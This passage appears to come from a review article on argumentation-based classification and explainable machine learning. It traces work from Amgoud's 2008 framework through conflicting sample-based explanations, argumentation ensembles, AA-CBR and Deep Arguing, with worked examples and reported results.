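The problem is worse when the hypothesis is a neural network, because the reason given for the class is then the whole network. The user learns that the network assigns this class and fits the training examples, but not which features of the case mattered.

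### From whole hypotheses to feature values

Amgoud later worked on this second problem. In seminar slides, Amgoud (2021) defines a classifier as a function from possible cases to classes, which is how the 2008 article defined a hypothesis. The 2008 article used the function as the reason for a classification, while the later work treats it as a black box, a system whose inner workings the user cannot follow, and seeks to explain its output. The slides list three purposes for explaining the output: feedback for users, trust in the model's decisions, and better outcomes from the model.

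In *Explaining black-box classification models with arguments* (2021), Amgoud uses arguments for a class, which give reasons why the classifier predicts it, and arguments against a class, which give reasons why it does not. Both types describe the classifier's general behaviour, and each can be generated from the other. Amgoud uses them to define several kinds of explanation for individual predictions.

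One common kind is the abductive explanation, a smallest set of feature values sufficient for the classifier to give its prediction. Suppose the black box is the most specific sound hypothesis from the sunny-day example, which accepts only medium pressure, medium or high temperature, and low or medium humidity. For the day described above, "low pressure" and "high humidity" are each an abductive explanation of "not sunny", and each is far shorter than a list of eight hypotheses.

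In 2022, Amgoud and Jonathan Ben-Naim also proposed axioms for what a good explanation method should guarantee and worked out which families of methods satisfy each one, according to the "Empowering Data-driven AI by Argumentation and Persuasion" chair, a research programme at ANITI, an AI institute in Toulouse. Amgoud and Serrurier had checked their 2008 framework against general requirements too, but those concerned the consistency of the classes, not the quality of the explanations.

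### When explanations conflict

Confirming that some feature values are sufficient for a prediction requires checking every possible case that has them. This is rarely practical for a black box, so popular tools such as Anchors and LIME work from a sample of cases. *Leveraging Argumentation for Generating Robust Sample-based Explanations* (Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier, 2023) shows that explanations from a sample can contradict each other. Suppose a bank's classifier accepts one customer "because the age is at most 45" and rejects another "because the salary is at most 50K". A 30-year-old who earns 40K fits both explanations, so at least one must be wrong.

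Amgoud and colleagues adapt two of the 2022 axioms to this setting. Success requires at least one explanation for every case in the sample. Coherence requires that no possible case fit the explanations of two different classes. They prove that no method can guarantee both for every sample. In their example with seven cases, any coherent choice of explanations leaves at least one case unexplained.

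Their solution is to treat the explanations as arguments that can conflict. Each argument pairs a minimal set of feature values with the class that all sampled cases with those values receive. Two arguments attack each other if they support different classes and a single case could fit both. The method then finds the stable extensions, selects some of them by a chosen rule, and keeps only the arguments that belong to every selected extension.

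The four sunny-day examples can serve as a sample if we treat their labels as a black box's predictions. They give six arguments:

| Class | Sufficient feature values in the sample |
|---|---|
| Not sunny | low pressure |
| Not sunny | high humidity |
| Not sunny | medium temperature and medium humidity |
| Sunny | medium pressure |
| Sunny | low humidity |
| Sunny | high temperature |

Each argument has at least one attacker. For example, "low pressure" and "low humidity" attack each other because a day can have both. No argument belongs to all five stable extensions, so a method that uses every extension explains nothing. A less cautious method selects only the extensions that explain the most cases. Here it selects one, which gives "low pressure" as the reason for "not sunny" and "medium pressure" as the reason for "sunny". These reasons explain all four days and never conflict.

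Amgoud and colleagues claim too much when they call coherent explanations correct, because coherence only prevents explanations from contradicting each other. For example, if the black box is the most specific sound hypothesis, it also rejects high humidity, so medium pressure is not sufficient for "sunny".

Amgoud and colleagues tested the methods on five datasets. With a sample of half of all possible cases, no dataset had more than 3.5% of its arguments free of attackers. Even with a sample of about 94%, the figure was only between 39% and 67%. They then measured the percentage of cases that each coherent method could explain:

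| Dataset | Using all extensions | Using the largest extensions | Using the extensions that explain the most cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0 | 40 | 14 |
| Diabetes | 0 | 60 | 36 |
| Titanic | 0 | 43 | 81 |
| Recidivism | 0 | 48 | 96 |
| Lending | 0 | 48 | 42 |

The last method beat the second on only two of the five datasets, although it was designed specifically to explain more cases. This is probably because several extensions can tie for first place and have few arguments in common.

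### An ensemble of competing rules

*Explainable Ensemble Classification Model based on Argumentation* (Abchiche-Mimouni, Amgoud and Zehraoui, 2023) describes the later project closest to the 2008 design. An ensemble combines the predictions of several classifiers, usually by a vote. In this model, the arguments are rules extracted from each classifier, together with a body of expert knowledge. Each extracted rule has a weight between 0 and 1 for its certainty, and expert knowledge always has weight 1. As in the 2008 design, an attack succeeds unless the attacked argument is stronger.

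Suppose one classifier yields the rule "high temperature means sunny" with weight 0.8, and another yields "low pressure means not sunny" with weight 0.9. The rules are incompatible because a day can have both high temperature and low pressure. The second rule defeats the first, and if there are no other arguments, only the second survives. The more cautious of the paper's two ensembles uses only rules that belong to every stable extension, so it classifies all low-pressure days as not sunny and leaves the rest undecided. The other ensemble settles conflicts by certainty first and then by the number of classifiers that supplied each rule.

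Expert knowledge here supplies arguments that no learned rule can defeat, as training examples did in 2008. It can defeat a rule by containing an incompatible one, by blocking the rule in certain circumstances, or by showing that the rule's conditions do not hold. Unlike undercutting in 2008, defeating one rule does not defeat the others from the same classifier. The explanation is also shorter, since the user sees the rule that produced the prediction instead of a complete hypothesis.

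The three-page paper reports no experiments. ANITI mentions a study in healthcare in which the approach "competes with existing ensemble methods", but gives no figures. Two of the three researchers had already worked on a related system. Sendi, Abchiche-Mimouni and Zehraoui (2019) report in *Towards a transparent deep ensemble method based on multiagent argumentation* that their method improved on deep learning while also explaining its predictions.

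### Past cases as arguments

Other researchers build arguments from past cases alone, without hypotheses. Wardeh, Coenen and Bench-Capon (2011) describe one such system in *Multiagent Based Classification Using Argumentation From Experience*. Several agents dispute the class of a new case, each using its own records, and they can form groups and move between them.

In 2016 Kristijonas Čyras, Ken Satoh and Francesca Toni introduced AA-CBR, short for abstract argumentation for case-based reasoning. It starts from a default class and treats past cases as possible exceptions. Suppose beans from a bag are white by default, but a past case records a small black bean. This case attacks the default. A second past case, a small wrinkled white bean, is an exception to the exception, so it attacks the first case. AA-CBR classifies a new bean after excluding the past cases that do not apply to it:

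- For a large bean, neither past case applies, so the answer is white.
- For a small smooth bean, only the first case applies and defeats the default, so the answer is black.
- For a small wrinkled bean, the second case defeats the first and so defends the default, and the answer is white.

The explanation consists of particular past cases and the order in which they override each other, which a user can check against the records.

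Kakas and Michael identify AA-CBR as the case-based reasoning that results from keeping only the 2008 framework's training examples. AA-CBR does use similar arguments, but its attacks are different. In the 2008 framework, the small black bean (adapted from Kakas and Michael's example) could not attack a general default, because the two are not equivalent cases. AA-CBR adds the idea that a more specific case can override a more general one, which lets it classify new cases without any hypotheses.

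### Neural networks that learn the debate

AA-CBR handles only two classes and works best with yes-or-no features. Gould and Toni (2025), in *Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Case-Based Reasoning*, removed both limits with Gradual AA-CBR, which learns from data how strong each case is and how strongly cases attack or support each other. On a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms, it reached 98% accuracy, against 48% for AA-CBR and 99% for a simple neural network. On Glioma, a brain tumour dataset, it reached 86%, against 67% for AA-CBR and 85% for the neural network.

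These were the best results observed, and training often failed. The model could learn from only 16% of the starting points tried on a breast cancer dataset and 11% on Glioma. From the others, training could get stuck with the model still putting every case in the same class.

Gould and Toni (2026), in *Deep Arguing*, describe a successor that can also classify images. It works in five steps:

1. It groups the training data into clusters and keeps the examples nearest the cluster centres as its stored cases. It also adds one target argument for each class.
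2. One neural network gives every argument a base score, its strength before any attack or support. Another network estimates how exceptional each case is compared with the others.
3. More exceptional cases attack less exceptional ones of other classes and support those of their own class. A further constraint weakens links that skip over an intermediate case.
4. The new case attacks the stored cases that are irrelevant to it, which reduces their influence.
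5. The system updates the strengths for a fixed number of rounds and chooses the class whose target argument ends up strongest.

In each round, the strength of argument i is

sᵢ = max(0, bᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ sⱼ)

where bᵢ is its base score, sⱼ is the previous strength of argument j, and wⱼᵢ is the weight of the link from j to i. The weight is negative for an attack and positive for a support.

Suppose the system has stored one picture of a ship and one of a truck, each with base score 1. The two target arguments, "ship" and "truck", each have base score 0.5. Each picture supports its own target with weight 0.4 and attacks the other with weight −0.4. A new picture reduces the truck picture's strength to 0.1 and the ship picture's to 0.9. The ship target then has strength 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the truck target has 0.18, so the answer is "ship".

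The system can trace an error back through every step to the networks, so it can train them together with the debate. In the 2008 framework, by contrast, someone has to supply the hypotheses and their ranking in advance.

Gould and Toni compared Deep Arguing with an ordinary neural network built on the same feature extractor and, for tabular data, with a decision tree. The table gives F1 scores averaged over five runs. F1 combines the share of a model's predictions for a class that are correct with the share of that class's members it identifies, and the highest possible score is 100.

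| Dataset | Deep Arguing | Neural network | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 78.8 | 79.0 | 78.1 |
| Bank | 76.8 | 77.4 | 72.3 |
| Chess | 75.9 | 82.4 | 56.5 |
| Covertype | 67.1 | 67.3 | 54.2 |
| Glioma | 82.3 | 81.4 | 82.0 |
| Higgs | 76.7 | 77.9 | 70.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 84.0 | 82.7 | – |
| MNIST (images) | 96.3 | 93.5 | – |
| Fashion-MNIST (images) | 84.8 | 81.4 | – |

The debate therefore reduces accuracy only slightly, except on the chess data. The leads on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST are less certain than they look, because the ordinary network's scores had a standard deviation of about five points between runs. Gradual AA-CBR ran out of time on five of the six tabular datasets and scored 34.1 on Glioma. Its much better result in the 2025 paper came from a favourable starting point.

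Deep Arguing explains a prediction by showing part of its graph of stored cases. In one example it classifies a picture as a ship rather than a truck. In the graph, the new picture makes all but one of the stored trucks irrelevant. The only stored ship it makes irrelevant is one photographed from above. This is easier to read than a list of network weights, but the user still cannot see why the networks rated one picture as more exceptional than another. The opaque part of the 2008 framework was the hypothesis behind each argument, while in Deep Arguing it is the strength of the links between arguments. Gould and Toni measured how well the system classifies but did not test how well people understand its graphs.

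### Reception and influence

Surveys have treated the 2008 framework as a theoretical contribution. Cocarascu and Toni describe its advantages as "theoretical, rather than of an experimental nature" and say that it supports explanations "in principle". Their overview lists applications for other methods, such as law, medicine and robot football, but none for this one.

Rago, Čyras and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentation and Machine Learning*, leave the framework out of their review because it addresses a typical machine-learning task without explicitly using machine learning. The boundary is not sharp, since they include a 2022 system that they call a "non-ML-based approach" to classification, though it does learn rules from data. They also criticise the field for its lack of implementations and of user studies to support the supposed benefits of argumentation. Both criticisms apply to the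 2008 article, and the second also applies to Deep Arguing.

The evidence that the article influenced later systems is weak. Both of these surveys cite it, as do Kakas and Michael. The 2023 papers on conflicting explanations and on ensembles do not, even though Amgoud is an author of both. The paper on conflicting explanations traces its method to her work from 2021 and 2022. It also contrasts explaining a black box with classifying by argument, and its example of classifying by argument is a 2020 system by Cocarascu, Toni and others.

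Gould and Toni do not cite the 2008 article in either paper and present their models as descendants of AA-CBR. The work of Amgoud's that they cite is a 2019 paper with Dragan Doder on attacks of varying strength. Such attacks are central to both of Gould and Toni's models but absent from the 2008 framework.
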